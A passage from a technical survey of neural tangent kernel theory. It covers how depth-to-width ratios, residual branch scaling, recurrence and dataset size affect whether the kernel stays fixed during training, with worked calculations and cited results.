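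| $0<s<1$ | Proportional to $m^{1-s}$ | Vanishes | Moves |
| $s=1$ | Fixed | Vanishes | Moves |

The third row separates two effects that occur together in the proportional limit: the kernel's randomness at initialisation and its movement during training. With $s=\tfrac12$, increasing the width from 100 to 10,000 and the depth from 10 to 100 keeps $\gamma$ at 1, while $L/m$ falls from 0.1 to 0.01. The kernel becomes more predictable at initialisation but moves just as much during training. So a network with a small depth-to-width ratio can still violate the fixed-Hessian assumption if its output scaling differs from the NTK one.

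Yaida derives this for smooth nonlinearities, which excludes the ReLU. The expansion works only for small $\gamma$, so it does not describe μP networks, where $\gamma=L$. It also does not determine which scaling gives the best trained networks, which Yaida regards as an open question.

### One training step in the proportional limit

Hanin and Nica's theorem gives the size of the kernel's first change but not its distribution. In 2026, Li presented joint work with Hanin and Noci that describes one full training step when $L/m$ approaches a positive constant.

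An ordinary ReLU network has no useful limit of this kind, because the angle between any two inputs goes to zero as depth grows with width. Li therefore uses shaped activations, which become closer to linear as the network gets wider. The shaped ReLU has slope $1+c_+/\sqrt m$ for positive inputs and $1+c_-/\sqrt m$ for negative ones. With $c_+=0$, $c_-=-1$ and width $m=10{,}000$, the slopes are 1 and 0.99.

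For two inputs whose hidden values have correlation $\rho$, a shaped layer raises the correlation on average by about

$$\frac{(c_+-c_-)^2}{2\pi m}\Big(\sqrt{1-\rho^2}-\rho\arccos\rho\Big),$$

apart from a further average effect of the random weights. An ordinary ReLU layer has the same expression in brackets, but with $1/\pi$ in front. At $\rho=0.5$ it raises the correlation by 0.11. The shaped layer in the example raises it by only about 0.000005, so 10,000 layers add roughly 0.05.

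Let $\Phi^{(\ell)}$ be the matrix of inner products between the hidden values of different inputs, divided by $m$. Its update from layer to layer has the form

$$\Phi^{(\ell+1)}=\Phi^{(\ell)}+\frac{b(\Phi^{(\ell)})}{m}+\frac{\text{random term}}{\sqrt m},$$

where $b$ is the effect of the nonlinearity. Over $L$ layers, the second term adds up to about $L/m$ and the random terms to about $\sqrt{L/m}$, so both stay finite. In the limit, $\Phi$ follows a stochastic differential equation, which is a differential equation with continuous random noise, and $\ell/m$ plays the role of time. *Bayesian Inference with Shaped Deep Non-linear MLPs* (2026) uses the same description of the network before training.

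Li extends this to training by splitting each weight matrix into the part that the forward and backward passes have already revealed and a remainder that is still random. This gives a second set of equations, which run backwards from the output.

The kernel is a sum of $L$ terms of order one, so the learning rate must be proportional to $1/L$ for the output to change by a finite amount, whereas under μP the learning rate in this notation grows in proportion to $m$. At the $1/L$ rate, one step changes $\Phi$ by an amount that does not vanish as the network grows. Each layer adds about $1/m$ to this change, so $L$ layers give the same factor of $L/m$ as in the work of Hanin and Nica and of Yaida.

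This differs from feature learning under μP. In the proportional limit, changing one layer's weights changes the next layer's values by about $1/(L\sqrt m)$, whereas maximal updates in deep networks would require $1/L$. Li suggests judging feature learning by the change in the kernels instead of individual units, since the kernels still change even though each layer's direct effect is much smaller.

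For a single example and squared loss, the kernel value is also the only nonzero eigenvalue of the Gauss-Newton matrix. So at any fixed positive $L/m$, this curvature changes in the first step however wide the network is. Li has derived the equations for nonlinear networks and several examples, but only for one step. Li expects the method to extend to any fixed number of steps, and preliminary experiments suggest that learning rates transfer between network sizes in this limit. If the number of examples grows too, the quantity to hold constant is depth times the number of examples, divided by width.

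## How convolutional, recurrent and residual networks differ

In a plain fully connected network, where every layer has its own random weights, the errors of infinite-width theory add up to about $L/m$. These errors add up differently in convolutional, recurrent and residual networks. Convolutional networks use the same small set of weights at every position of an image, and recurrent networks use the same matrix at every step of a sequence. Residual networks add a correction to the signal at each layer instead of replacing it. As a result, infinite-width theory fails at much smaller depths in recurrent networks than in plain ones, and in some residual networks it becomes more accurate with depth.

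### Convolutional networks

A convolutional layer computes each of its values from a small patch of the previous layer, often 3×3 positions. It has several channels, each with its own weights, and the number of channels serves as the width $m$. Matveev and colleagues tested whether the depth-to-width ratio $L/m$ also governs the kernel of these networks. They used tanh networks with 2 to 32 convolutional layers and 16 to 256 channels, giving ratios from 0.008 to 2. The task was to tell aeroplanes from frogs in 2,048 small CIFAR-10 images.

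The experiments compared an ordered, a critical and a chaotic initialisation. Every network was trained by gradient descent on the squared loss, using all the images at every step. The learning rate was 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue of the initial kernel, which is half the stability limit. Training stopped when the mean squared error reached 0.1, or after 100,000 steps.

As in fully connected networks, the kernel's dispersion before training grew with $L/m$ in critical and chaotic networks and stayed small in ordered ones. At critical initialisation, sufficiently large networks with the same $L/m$ had about the same dispersion, regardless of the number of channels. In chaotic and ordered networks, dispersion also depended on the number of channels.

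Kernel rotation during training generally increased with $L/m$ in all three regimes. In ordered networks with 256 channels, rotation grew tenfold with depth while the initial dispersion hardly changed. Across all the ordered networks, the rank correlation between dispersion and rotation was only 0.45.

Some of the rotation in ordered networks may come from longer training, because deep ordered networks learn slowly, and the deepest did not learn at all. Longer training does not explain the trend in the other two regimes, where convolutional networks with a larger $L/m$ needed fewer steps. At critical initialisation, networks with the same $L/m$ but different numbers of channels rotated by different amounts, so $L/m$ predicted the dispersion there but not the rotation.

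Rotation doesn't measure changes in the kernel's overall size, which matter for the learning rate. If every kernel entry doubles, the rotation is zero but the largest stable learning rate halves. At small $L/m$, the convolutional kernels rotated little but their total relative change was still of order one, so they mostly changed in size. The learning rate was half the initial limit, so a doubling of the kernel would have lowered the limit to the learning rate used.

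Matveev and colleagues repeated the experiment with fully connected networks that had nine times as many units per layer as the convolutional networks had channels, so each unit summed as many inputs as a unit with a 3×3 filter. At small ratios, the kernels of the critical and chaotic fully connected networks stayed nearly constant, while the kernels of the convolutional networks rotated much more. The convolutional networks' kernels also rotated more at the same initial dispersion, but rotation grew faster with the ratio in the fully connected networks. The matching may favour the fully connected networks, because their output layer sums nine times as many units.

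These results come from one task and one family of networks, with three training runs per configuration. They are good evidence that depth makes convolutional kernels less stable, but they do not establish what happens as depth and width go to infinity together.

### Reusing one matrix at every step

In a recurrent network, the number of steps $t$ plays the role of depth. Seleznova (2026), in *How Long Does Infinite Width Last?*, calculated exactly how signals grow in a linear recurrent network at initialisation. Without new inputs, the state after $t$ steps is $h_t=W^th_0$. The entries of $W$ are independent complex Gaussians with variance $1/m$, since modern linear recurrent models often use complex weights. The average squared length of the state, relative to its starting value, is

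$$Q_t=\frac{m}{(t+1)(t+2)}\left[\prod_{j=0}^{t+1}\Big(1+\frac jm\Big)-\prod_{j=0}^{t+1}\Big(1-\frac jm\Big)\right].$$

At infinite width, $Q_t$ is 1 at every step. It is also exactly 1 at any width if each step uses a new random matrix, as in a feedforward network. The table gives the values for width 10,000.

| Steps $t$ | $t/m$ | $Q_t$, same matrix | $Q_t$, new matrix each step |
|---|---|---|---|
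| 100 | 0.01 | 1.04 | 1 |
| 200 | 0.02 | 1.82 | 1 |
| 300 | 0.03 | 9.9 | 1 |
| 400 | 0.04 | 177 | 1 |

The signal grows because repeated multiplication by one matrix amplifies the same directions each time. If $W$ has an eigenvalue of size $1+1/\sqrt m$, which is 1.01 at this width, each step multiplies the corresponding part of the state by 1.01. That part grows by a factor of 2.7 after 100 steps and 54 after 400. When each layer has a new matrix, the layers have no common direction to amplify, so the amplification in one layer is unrelated to that in the next.

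The infinite-width prediction therefore holds only while $t$ is much smaller than $\sqrt m$. If $t=c\sqrt m$, $Q_t$ approaches $\frac{2}{c^2}\sinh\frac{c^2}{2}$ as the width grows. If $t$ grows faster than $\sqrt m$, $Q_t$ goes to infinity. At width 4,096, $\sqrt m$ is only 64 steps, which is short for a model meant to process long sequences.

Seleznova also showed that gradients obey the same formula and that real Gaussian weights make the signal at least as large. In experiments with ReLU recurrent networks, the signal grew even faster. These results don't cover the tangent kernel or training. Since the kernel is built from products of signals and gradients, it probably also departs from its infinite-width value within about $\sqrt m$ steps, but no one has proved this.

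### Why small residual branches help

A linear residual layer computes

$$h^{(\ell+1)}=h^{(\ell)}+\frac{a}{\sqrt m}\,Wh^{(\ell)},$$

where the second term is the residual branch and $a$ is the branch factor. As in the earlier calculation for plain layers, $Wh^{(\ell)}$ is a vector $g$ of independent standard Gaussians times the length of $h^{(\ell)}$. If $g_1$ is the component of $g$ along $h^{(\ell)}$, then

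$$\|h^{(\ell+1)}\|^2=\|h^{(\ell)}\|^2\left(1+\frac{2a\,g_1}{\sqrt m}+\frac{a^2\|g\|^2}{m}\right).$$

The factor in brackets has mean $1+a^2$ and variance $(4a^2+2a^4)/m$. With $a=1$, the average squared signal doubles at every layer, and the relative variance per layer is $1.5/m$, not much less than the $2/m$ of a plain layer. With $a=1/\sqrt L$, the average grows by a factor of at most $e$ over the whole network, and the variances of all $L$ layers add up to about $4/m$, regardless of depth. With $a=1/L$, the variances add up to about $4/(Lm)$, so deeper networks are less random.

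The table shows the standard deviation of the squared signal as a multiple of its mean, for networks of width 100.

| Layers | Depth 100 | Depth 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 2.5 | 20,000 |
| Residual, $a=1$ | 1.9 | 1,700 |
| Residual, $a=1/\sqrt L$ | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Residual, $a=1/L$ | 0.02 | 0.006 |

A residual network needs small enough branch factors, as well as skip connections, to keep its signal bounded as depth grows. Hayou showed that in a ReLU residual network with branch factors $a_1,\dots,a_L$, the average squared signal grows by the product of the factors $1+a_\ell^2/2$. This product stays bounded as depth grows if and only if $\sum_\ell a_\ell^2$ does. If all branches have the same factor $L^{-\gamma}$, the smallest $\gamma$ that keeps the product bounded is $\tfrac12$.

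The kernel behaves similarly. Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau (2019), in *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel*, found that the infinite-width kernel of a residual network without branch factors grows like $L(1+\sigma_w^2/2)^{L-1}$, where $\sigma_w^2/m$ is the variance of the initial weights. With $\sigma_w^2=2$ and 100 layers, this is about $6\times10^{31}$, and the largest stable learning rate shrinks accordingly. Multiplying the branch at layer $\ell$ by $1/\sqrt\ell$ reduces the growth to about $L^2$, or 10,000 for the same depth. The kernel still grows with depth because the sum of $1/\ell$ over the layers diverges, though only logarithmically.

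Branch factors also limit the kernel's dispersion. Littwin, Galanti and Wolf (2020), in *On Random Kernels of Residual Architectures*, studied ReLU residual networks whose branches each contain $b$ weight matrices. For large widths, they proved approximately that

$$\frac{\mathbb E[\Theta(x,x)^2]}{\mathbb E[\Theta(x,x)]^2}\ \le\ \exp\left[\frac1m\left(5b+C\sum_{\ell=1}^L\frac{a_\ell^2}{1+a_\ell^2}\right)\right]$$

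for some constant $C$. With $a_\ell=1/\sqrt L$ the sum is less than 1, so the dispersion is at most of order $1/m$ at any depth. A plain network needs a width proportional to its depth to keep the dispersion bounded, which requires about $L^3$ parameters. A residual network can keep the same width at every depth and needs only about $L$.

Littwin and colleagues measured the dispersion at width 500, using 5,000 initialisations per network. It stayed nearly constant with depth in residual networks and grew exponentially in plain ones. Their bound covers only the kernel value of an input with itself, but values between different inputs behaved the same way in the experiment.

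### Limits that commute

If randomness does not accumulate with depth, how width and depth grow should not matter. In *Width and Depth Limits Commute in Residual Networks*, Hayou and Yang proved this at initialisation for ReLU residual networks whose branches are multiplied by $1/\sqrt L$. For an input of length $\sqrt d$, the variance of a last-layer unit approaches $\sqrt e\approx1.649$ whichever limit is taken first. At infinite width, it is already 1.61 with five layers. In their experiments with width and depth both 500, the values of a last-layer unit across initialisations were close to Gaussian in the residual network and heavy-tailed in the plain one.

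The similarity between the hidden values of two inputs also has a single limit. It differs from that limit by at most a constant times $1/\sqrt m+1/\sqrt L$, and Hayou later improved the depth term to $1/L$.

Training makes the problem harder because the proof for initialisation relies on the weights of different layers being independent. The first update to any layer depends on the signal from all the earlier layers and the gradient from all the later ones, so the weights are no longer independent after one step.

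Zhang and Hayou overcame this for linear residual networks with μP scaling and branch factors of $1/\sqrt L$. For one training example $x$ with target $y$, the output after the first step approaches

$$f_1=\eta\,y\,e\,\frac{\|x\|^2}{d},$$

where $e\approx2.718$. This holds however width and depth grow, and they proved that a single limit also exists after any fixed number of steps.

With ordinary gradient descent, this convergence holds in probability, meaning that the chance of a network being far from the limit falls to zero. It does not hold in mean square, because rare initialisations produce enormous outputs. The proof uses a network of large fixed width $m$ and depth $L$, with initial weights that amplify the signal at every layer. Ignoring slower-growing terms in the exponents, such weights occur with probability at least $e^{-L^2/(8m)}$ and give a squared output of at least $e^{L^2/m}$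 after one step. The average squared output is at least the product of these two bounds, which grows without limit as depth increases.

Gradient clipping, a common technique that shortens any update longer than a set maximum, removes this problem. With clipping, Zhang and Hayou proved that the root-mean-square error is at most

$$C_T\left(\frac1{\sqrt m}+\frac1{\sqrt L}\right)$$

throughout the first $T$ steps. The constant $C_T$ does not depend on width or depth but may grow with $T$, so the theorem does not cover training runs that get longer as the network grows.

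The result was tested on a small regression task and on HIGGS, a particle-physics classification dataset, with depth-to-width ratios from 1/20 to 2. The outputs differed between ratios in small networks and approached a common value in larger ones. In the regression task, the width error fell like $1/\sqrt m$, as in the bound, but after the first few steps the depth error fell roughly like $1/L$, faster than the bound requires. Residual networks with ReLU, tanh and three other nonlinearities also converged to a common output over ten steps, although the theorem does not cover them.

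Yao, Wu and Gao (2025), in *Feature Learning Dynamics in Infinite-Depth Neural Networks*, studied nonlinear residual networks with one weight matrix per branch. During training, using the same matrix for signals and gradients creates a correlation that does not vanish as the width grows. But in a network of $L$ layers with branch factors of $1/\sqrt L$, each layer contributes only about $1/L^2$ to the correlation, so together they contribute about $1/L$. To test this, they replaced the initial weights in the backward pass with an independent random copy. Deep residual networks of width 128 trained almost exactly as before on CIFAR-10, whereas plain networks did not.

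### A single limit with a changing kernel

When the limits commute, networks of different shapes approach the same limit, but the kernel need not stay constant. Zhang and Hayou use μP scaling, so the network learns features in this common limit.

Their equations make it possible to calculate the kernel after the first step. Take an input of length $\sqrt d$. The initial output is zero in the limit, and the kernel value starts at $e\approx2.72$. If one step without clipping moves the output to $f_1$, the kernel value becomes

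$$\Theta_1=e\,\big(1+c+0.059\,c^2\big),\qquad c=\frac{f_1^2}{e}.$$

With a target of 3 and a learning rate of 0.184, one training step moves the output halfway to the target, to 1.5. The kernel value rises from 2.72 to 5.08, and the learning-rate limit based on it falls from 0.74 to 0.39. This happens in every sufficiently large network of this kind, whether its depth-to-width ratio is 0.001 or 10. Although the width and depth limits commute, a curvature measurement taken before training is wrong by almost a factor of two after that step.

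With NTK scaling instead of μP, $c$ becomes about $f_1^2/(em)$. At width 10,000, the same change in output raises the kernel by only about 0.008%. Branch factors therefore control how much randomness accumulates with depth, while the output scale determines how much the kernel changes during training.

### Choosing between $1/\sqrt L$ and $1/L$

At initialisation, the contributions of different branches point in unrelated directions, so $L$ contributions of size $a$ add up to about $a\sqrt L$. This total is of order one when $a=1/\sqrt L$, but when $a=1/L$ it shrinks like $1/\sqrt L$, and the untrained branches have no effect on the signal as $L\to\infty$. Hayou calls this limit trivial because the last hidden layer separates the inputs no better than the first.

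That objection applies only to untrained networks. Training pushes the branches in related directions, so $L$ changes of size $1/L$ can add up to a change of order one. In a trained network with branch factors of $1/L$, nearly everything the branches add to the signal therefore comes from training.

Depth-μP is the combination of μP with branch factors of $1/\sqrt L$. It makes learning rates transfer between depths if each branch contains one weight matrix, but the blocks of a transformer, the architecture of most language models, contain several. Researchers had noticed that transfer fails in such networks, and in December 2025 Yao and colleagues proposed an explanation. They studied branches with two weight matrices,

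$$h^{(\ell)}=h^{(\ell-1)}+\frac1{\sqrt{Lm}}W_2^{(\ell)}\,\sigma\big(z^{(\ell)}\big),\qquad z^{(\ell)}=\frac1{\sqrt m}W_1^{(\ell)}h^{(\ell-1)}.$$

The gradient for $W_1$ contains the factor $1/\sqrt L$, so each update changes the internal values $z$ by only about $1/\sqrt L$. As depth grows, these values stop changing and the first matrix no longer learns features. The second matrix keeps learning, even though its gradient also contains the factor $1/\sqrt L$, because its effect on the signal adds up over all the layers. Each layer changes the signal by about $1/L$, so together they change it by an amount of order one.

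Yao and colleagues confirmed the $1/\sqrt L$ decline in ReLU networks of width 128 on CIFAR-10. They then multiplied the learning rate of $W_1$ by $\sqrt L$, a factor of 8 at depth 64. With this correction, the internal values kept changing at every depth they tried. The best base learning rate was about 0.5 at depths 3, 6 and 9, whereas without the correction it rose from about 0.5 at depth 3 to about 1 at depths 6 and 9. At depth 64, the corrected network had lower training and test losses than the uncorrected one.

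Another solution is to use branch factors of $1/L$, as in the CompleteP parameterisation. In *Don't be lazy*, Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared this factor with $1/\sqrt L$ and with μP without a depth factor, using two transformer shapes of about the same total size. The table gives the loss on held-out text.

| Branch factor | 32 layers, width 1,984 | 179 layers, width 832 |
|---|---|---|
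| None (μP) | 2.302 | 2.386 |
| $1/\sqrt L$ | 2.326 | 2.417 |
| $1/L$ (CompleteP) | 2.286 | 2.330 |

CompleteP used about 12% less training compute than μP in the shallower model and 34% less in the deeper one. A depth factor of $1/\sqrt L$ was worse than none. This is strong practical evidence for $1/L$ in transformers, although the loss does not measure how the kernel or the Hessian behaved during training.

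In the talk *ResNets of All Shapes and Sizes*, Chaintron (2026) arranged these choices in a phase diagram for branches with two matrices. If the branches are larger than the $1/\sqrt L$ scale, the signal explodes. At a smaller critical scale, corresponding to $1/L$, each layer's weights contribute substantially to the changes in that layer's features. Between the two scales, features still change, but almost entirely because the signal from earlier layers changes. The diagram's second axis is the output scale, and if it is too large, the network enters the kernel regime.

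Chizat proved in 2025 that residual networks at the critical scale have a well-defined limit during training as depth grows. Chaintron, Chizat and Maass (2026), in a paper also called *ResNets of All Shapes and Sizes*, extended this to networks that grow in every dimension. They distinguish the embedding dimension $D$, which is the number of values passed from block to block, from the hidden width $M$, the number of units inside each block. After a fixed number of training steps, the error relative to the infinite network is at most a constant times

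$$\frac1L+\sqrt{\frac{D}{LM}}+\frac1{\sqrt D}.$$

The proof assumes a form of clipping and requires $D$ to grow no faster than $M$. Depth appears only in the denominators, so a deeper network is closer to its limit. Depth can even make up for a small hidden width, because the second term depends on the product $LM$. (The limit is again one with feature learning.)

Chaintron and colleagues tested the formula on tanh networks with 50 layers, trained for 15 steps on ten examples. The errors in the hidden values followed the second and third terms closely. The errors in the output fell faster than the bound, which led them to conjecture that the second term should be $D/(LM)$ without the square root. Under this conjecture, the best way to use a given number of parameters is to increase $D$ and $M$ in proportion to the square of the depth, so doubling the depth would mean making the network four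 times as wide.

### The shape of the Llama 3.1 models

Llama 3.1 is a family of Meta language models in three sizes. Chaintron lists their dimensions. Taking the embedding dimension as the width $m$ gives the following ratios.

| Model | Layers $L$ | Embedding dimension $D$ | Hidden width $M$ | $L/m$ | $D/(LM)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 32 | 4,096 | 14,336 | 0.0078 | 0.0089 |
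| 70 billion | 80 | 8,192 | 28,672 | 0.0098 | 0.0036 |
| 405 billion | 126 | 16,384 | 53,248 | 0.0077 | 0.0024 |

In a plain ReLU network, a depth-to-width ratio of 0.008 to 0.010 would have a small but noticeable effect. By Seleznova and Kutyniok's formula, the kernel value $\Theta(x,x)$ would vary by about 17–19% between initialisations. A Llama layer contains several weight matrices in sequence, so counting matrices instead of layers would raise the ratio severalfold.

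The ratio $L/m$ hardly changes between the smallest and the largest model, even though the number of parameters grows fifty-fold. The family is therefore not approaching the limit in the theorem of Jacot and colleagues, where $L/m$ goes to zero. If these were plain networks, scaling them this way would not make their kernels more predictable.

The Llama models are residual networks, in which $L/m$ may not measure how much randomness accumulates. The formula of Chaintron and colleagues depends instead on $D/(LM)$, which falls by almost three quarters from the smallest Llama model to the largest. Their theorem is only a rough guide to Llama, because it requires a particular scaling of the branches, the output and the learning rates, and leaves out the normalisation layers that language models use to control the size of the signal.

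Neither ratio alone determines whether the kernel stays constant during training, because that also depends on the output scale, the learning rate and the length of training. The constants in the theorem of Chaintron and colleagues grow faster than exponentially with the number of training steps and examples, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee for a run as long as a language model's.

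## Data and training time growing with the network

Increasing the number of training examples $n$ can make the tangent kernel change more during training, because the parameters usually have to move further to fit more examples and training usually takes longer. A width that keeps the kernel nearly constant for 100 examples may therefore be too small for 100,000.

### How far the parameters move

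In the linearised model, the distance has an exact formula. The gradient of the squared loss is $J^\top r$, so every update is a combination of the rows of $J$, and the total displacement is $J^\top a$ for some vector $a$. To fit the data, this displacement must cancel the initial error $r(0)$, which means $JJ^\top a=Ka=-r(0)$. The squared distance is then

$$\|\theta_\infty-\theta_0\|^2=a^\top K a=r(0)^\top K^{-1}r(0)=\sum_{k=1}^n\frac{(q_k\cdot r(0))^2}{\lambda_k}.$$

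The parameters must move further to remove an error of a given size along an eigenvector with a smaller eigenvalue. In the earlier two-example case, the common part of the error contributes $8/4.351=1.84$ to the squared distance and the difference part contributes $2/1.649=1.21$, so the parameters move 1.75. The difference part makes up a fifth of the squared error but 40% of the squared distance.

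This is the shortest displacement that fits the data. Each new example adds a constraint, so the distance can never fall as $n$ grows. How fast it rises depends on the targets. Take the ReLU network with three layers of weights and $n$ inputs of length $\sqrt d$, all at right angles to one another. Its infinite-width kernel matrix has 3 on the diagonal and 0.686 everywhere else. The eigenvalue along $(1,\dots,1)$ is $2.314+0.686n$, and all the others are 2.314. With zero initial outputs, the distances are:

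| Examples $n$ | All targets 1 | Half the targets 1, half −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.04 | 2.08 |
| 100 | 1.19 | 6.57 |
| 1,000 | 1.21 | 20.8 |

If the linearised model can fit the targets on every possible input by moving its parameters a distance $D$, it never has to move them further than $D$ to fit a training set. If the targets are random noise and the eigenvalues stay bounded, the squared distance grows in proportion to the number of training examples $n$. Real labels usually fall between these two cases.

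### From distance to width

A similar bound holds for the real network. Suppose that the smallest eigenvalue of $K$ stays above $\lambda$ during training. The parameters move at speed $\|J^\top r\|$, and $\|J^\top r\|^2=r^\top Kr$ is at least $\lambda\|r\|^2$. The length of the error vector therefore obeys

$$\frac{d\|r\|}{dt}=-\frac{\|J^\top r\|^2}{\|r\|}\le-\sqrt\lambda\,\|J^\top r\|,$$

so it shrinks at least $\sqrt\lambda$ times as fast as the parameters move. The total distance is at most $\|r(0)\|/\sqrt\lambda$, or $\sqrt{n/\lambda}$ if every initial error has size 1.

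By the earlier bound on the kernel, each kernel value then changes by at most about $\sqrt{n/(\lambda m)}$. If no entry of an $n\times n$ matrix changes by more than $\delta$, no eigenvalue changes by more than $n\delta$. The width this requires depends on which eigenvalue has to stay constant:

- The largest eigenvalue is itself proportional to $n$ if most kernel values are positive, as in the example. Its relative change is then about $\delta$, which is small if $m$ is much larger than $n/\lambda$.
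- The smallest eigenvalue changes little only if $n\delta$ is well below $\lambda$, so $m$ must be much larger than $(n/\lambda)^3$.

With 1,000 examples and $\lambda=2.314$, these widths are about 430 and 81 million if all constants are 1. The learning-rate limit depends on the largest eigenvalue, while a guarantee that training removes every error depends on the smallest. The distance bound assumes that the smallest eigenvalue stays above $\lambda$, so the first estimate is only a heuristic. In practice $\lambda$ often falls as $n$ grows, because a larger dataset contains more nearly identical inputs. Both widths then grow faster with $n$ than they would if $\lambda$ were fixed.

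### The widths that proofs require

*Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (Du, Poczós and colleagues, 2018) proved that gradient descent on the squared loss converges exponentially fast to a perfect fit in a two-layer ReLU network if the network is wide enough and no two inputs are parallel. The proof relies on every unit's weights staying close to their initial values.

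For deep networks with smooth nonlinearities, Huang and Yau (2019), in *Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks and Neural Tangent Hierarchy*, proved convergence for widths above a multiple of $(n/\lambda)^3$, ignoring logarithmic factors. They compare this with an earlier theorem by Du, Lee and others that required $(n/\lambda')^4$, where $\lambda'$ is the smallest eigenvalue of one layer's contribution to the kernel and is typically much smaller than $\lambda$. Even if the two eigenvalues were equal, the fourth power would be 35 billion in the 1,000-example case. *Quadratic number of nodes is sufficient to learn a dataset* (2019) lowers the exponent to 2, but the exponents are not directly comparable because the theorems have different conditions.

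Some tasks need far less width. Ji and Telgarsky (2019), in *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error*, studied classification with two-layer ReLU networks. In their analysis, reaching a test error of $\epsilon$ takes about $1/\epsilon$ steps on $n \approx 1/\epsilon^2$ examples, and the width grows only like a power of the logarithms of $n$ and $1/\epsilon$. For an error of 1%, that is roughly 100 steps and 10,000 examples, ignoring constants and logarithms.

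The proof depends on the margin of the limiting kernel, which is how far a movement of the parameters of length 1 can push every training output towards its correct class. If the labels follow a simple rule, the margin can stay large as $n$ grows, so the parameters do not have to move much further, but with random labels the margin shrinks. Classification also requires only the correct sign for each output, whereas the theorems on squared loss require an exact fit.

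These theorems mostly treat depth as a constant. *Width Provably Matters in Optimization for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2019) does track depth in networks without nonlinearities, and finds that a width nearly proportional to depth is enough.

As with Zhu's computer-checked theorem, networks narrower than the width proved sufficient may also train successfully. The exponents fell because the proofs improved, while the networks stayed the same. Lee and colleagues' linear model closely matched a residual network trained on 50,000 images with only 1,024 channels, far fewer than the cube of the number of images, which is more than $10^{14}$. The theorems therefore provide little evidence that the kernel of a narrower network must change substantially.

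### Equations for a changing kernel

Huang and Yau also describe how the kernel changes. Its rate of change depends on the errors and on a function of three inputs, $\Theta^{(3)}$, which measures how a training step on the third input changes the kernel value of the first two. The rate of change of $\Theta^{(3)}$ depends in turn on a function of four inputs, and so on. Writing $\Theta^{(2)}$ for the tangent kernel and averaging the loss over the examples, they obtain

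$$\frac{d}{dt}\Theta^{(k)}(x_1,\dots,x_k)=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Theta^{(k+1)}(x_1,\dots,x_k,x_i)\,r_i .$$

They call this infinite list of equations the neural tangent hierarchy.

For the wide $uv$ network with a single input of 1, every function in the hierarchy has a simple form:

$$\Theta^{(3)}=\frac{4f}{m},\qquad \Theta^{(4)}=\frac{4\Theta}{m},\qquad \Theta^{(5)}=\frac{16f}{m^2},\qquad \Theta^{(6)}=\frac{16\Theta}{m^2}.$$

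Each pair is smaller than the previous one by a factor of order $m$. Huang and Yau proved a similar pattern for deep networks. Up to logarithmic factors, $\Theta^{(3)}$ starts at about $1/m$ and changes at a rate of at most about $1/m$. At time $t$, the kernel therefore changes at a rate of at most about $(1+t)/m$, which agrees with the $1/m$ scaling that Lee and colleagues had measured.

Over a run of length $t$, each kernel value can therefore change by a total of order $t^2/m$. With an averaged loss, fitting the data takes time of about $n/\lambda$, up to a logarithmic factor, so each value can change by about $(n/\lambda)^2/m$. Multiplying by $n$ and requiring the result to be less than $\lambda$ gives $m>(n/\lambda)^3$. The exponent is the same as in the distance argument, but here it comes from the length of training.

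To make the hierarchy usable, Huang and Yau cut it off at some level $k$ by assuming that $\Theta^{(k)}$ is constant. Cutting it off at $k=2$ gives the constant-kernel theory. The $uv$ network with a target of 3, which starts with an output of 0 and a kernel of 2, shows the effect of going further:

| Width $m$ | Final kernel, $k=2$ | Final kernel, $k=4$ | True final kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 3.46 | 3.61 |
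| 100 | 2 | 2.0874 | 2.0881 |

Their guarantee for deep networks lasts until a time of about $\sqrt{\lambda m/n}$, or until a second limit, slightly below $\sqrt m$, if that comes first. Before then, the error in the vector of outputs is at most of order

$$\frac{(1+t)\,t^{k-1}\sqrt n}{m^{k/2}}\,\min\Big(t,\frac n\lambda\Big).$$

More width makes the approximation more accurate and extends the period it covers, while more data does the opposite. With 1,000 examples, $\lambda=2.314$ and width 10,000, the guarantee lasts until about $t=5$ if the constants are 1, but fitting the data takes until at least $t=430$. If $\lambda$ stays constant, covering the whole run requires a width much greater than $n^{7/2}$ for $k=2$, or $n^3$ for $k=3$.

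Huang and Yau expect deeper networks to satisfy these conditions more easily, because each layer adds to the kernel and can raise $\lambda$. But they do not track how their other constants depend on depth. In a plain ReLU network, the kernel's randomness grows exponentially with $L/m$, so their argument does not establish that depth helps when depth and width grow together.

### Depth times data over width

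The clearest result for depth, width and data growing together concerns Bayesian inference, not gradient descent. If we draw a network's weights at random many times and keep only the networks that fit every training example exactly, the distribution of those networks is called the posterior. Hanin and Zlokapa (2022), in *Bayesian Interpolation with Deep Linear Networks*, calculated it exactly for networks without nonlinearities, at any depth, width and number of examples.

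Such a network computes $f(x)=w\cdot x$, where $w$ is the product of its weight matrices. If there are fewer examples than input dimensions, the training data determine $w$ only in the directions the inputs span. A fixed-kernel model learns nothing about the remaining directions, so its predictions there have the same variance before and after training. In a deep network the components of $w$ depend on one another, so if fitting the data requires large components in the spanned directions, large components in the other directions become more likely too.

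Let $V$ be the variance of predictions in the unobserved directions, relative to its value before training. Let $\nu$ be the squared length of $w$ that the data suggest, relative to the value expected before training. When $n$, $L$ and $m$ all go to infinity with $n/m$ and $L/m$ going to zero, Hanin and Zlokapa's result can be rearranged as

$$V\left(1+\frac{m}{Ln}\ln V\right)=\nu .$$

$V$ depends on the size of the network and dataset only through $Ln/m$. If this ratio is close to zero, $V$ is close to 1, its infinite-width value. If it is large, $V$ approaches $\nu$, so the network uses all the evidence in the data about the scale of $w$.

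Hanin and Zlokapa give a heuristic reason for the ratio $Ln/m$. A product of $L$ random $m\times m$ matrices shrinks all but about $m/L$ directions almost to nothing, so the ratio compares the number of examples, $n$, with the number of directions that remain. With width 100,000 and depth 100, about 1,000 directions remain, so the ratio is about 0.1 for 100 examples and 10 for 10,000.

The same ratio also governs a result about networks before training. Li, de Dios Pont and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Dyson Brownian Motions and the Free Log-Normal Limit*, studied the matrix of inner products between the last hidden layer's values for different inputs, divided by $m$. Suppose that this matrix starts as the identity, so all its eigenvalues are 1. Each random layer spreads the eigenvalues out by a variance of about $n/m$, and $L$ layers together produce a variance of $Ln/m$. In the limit,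 the eigenvalues follow a distribution called the free log-normal, which lies between the two values of

$$e^{\tau w}\Big(1+\frac1w\Big),\qquad w=\frac{-1\pm\sqrt{1+4/\tau}}{2},\qquad \tau=\frac{Ln}{m}.$$

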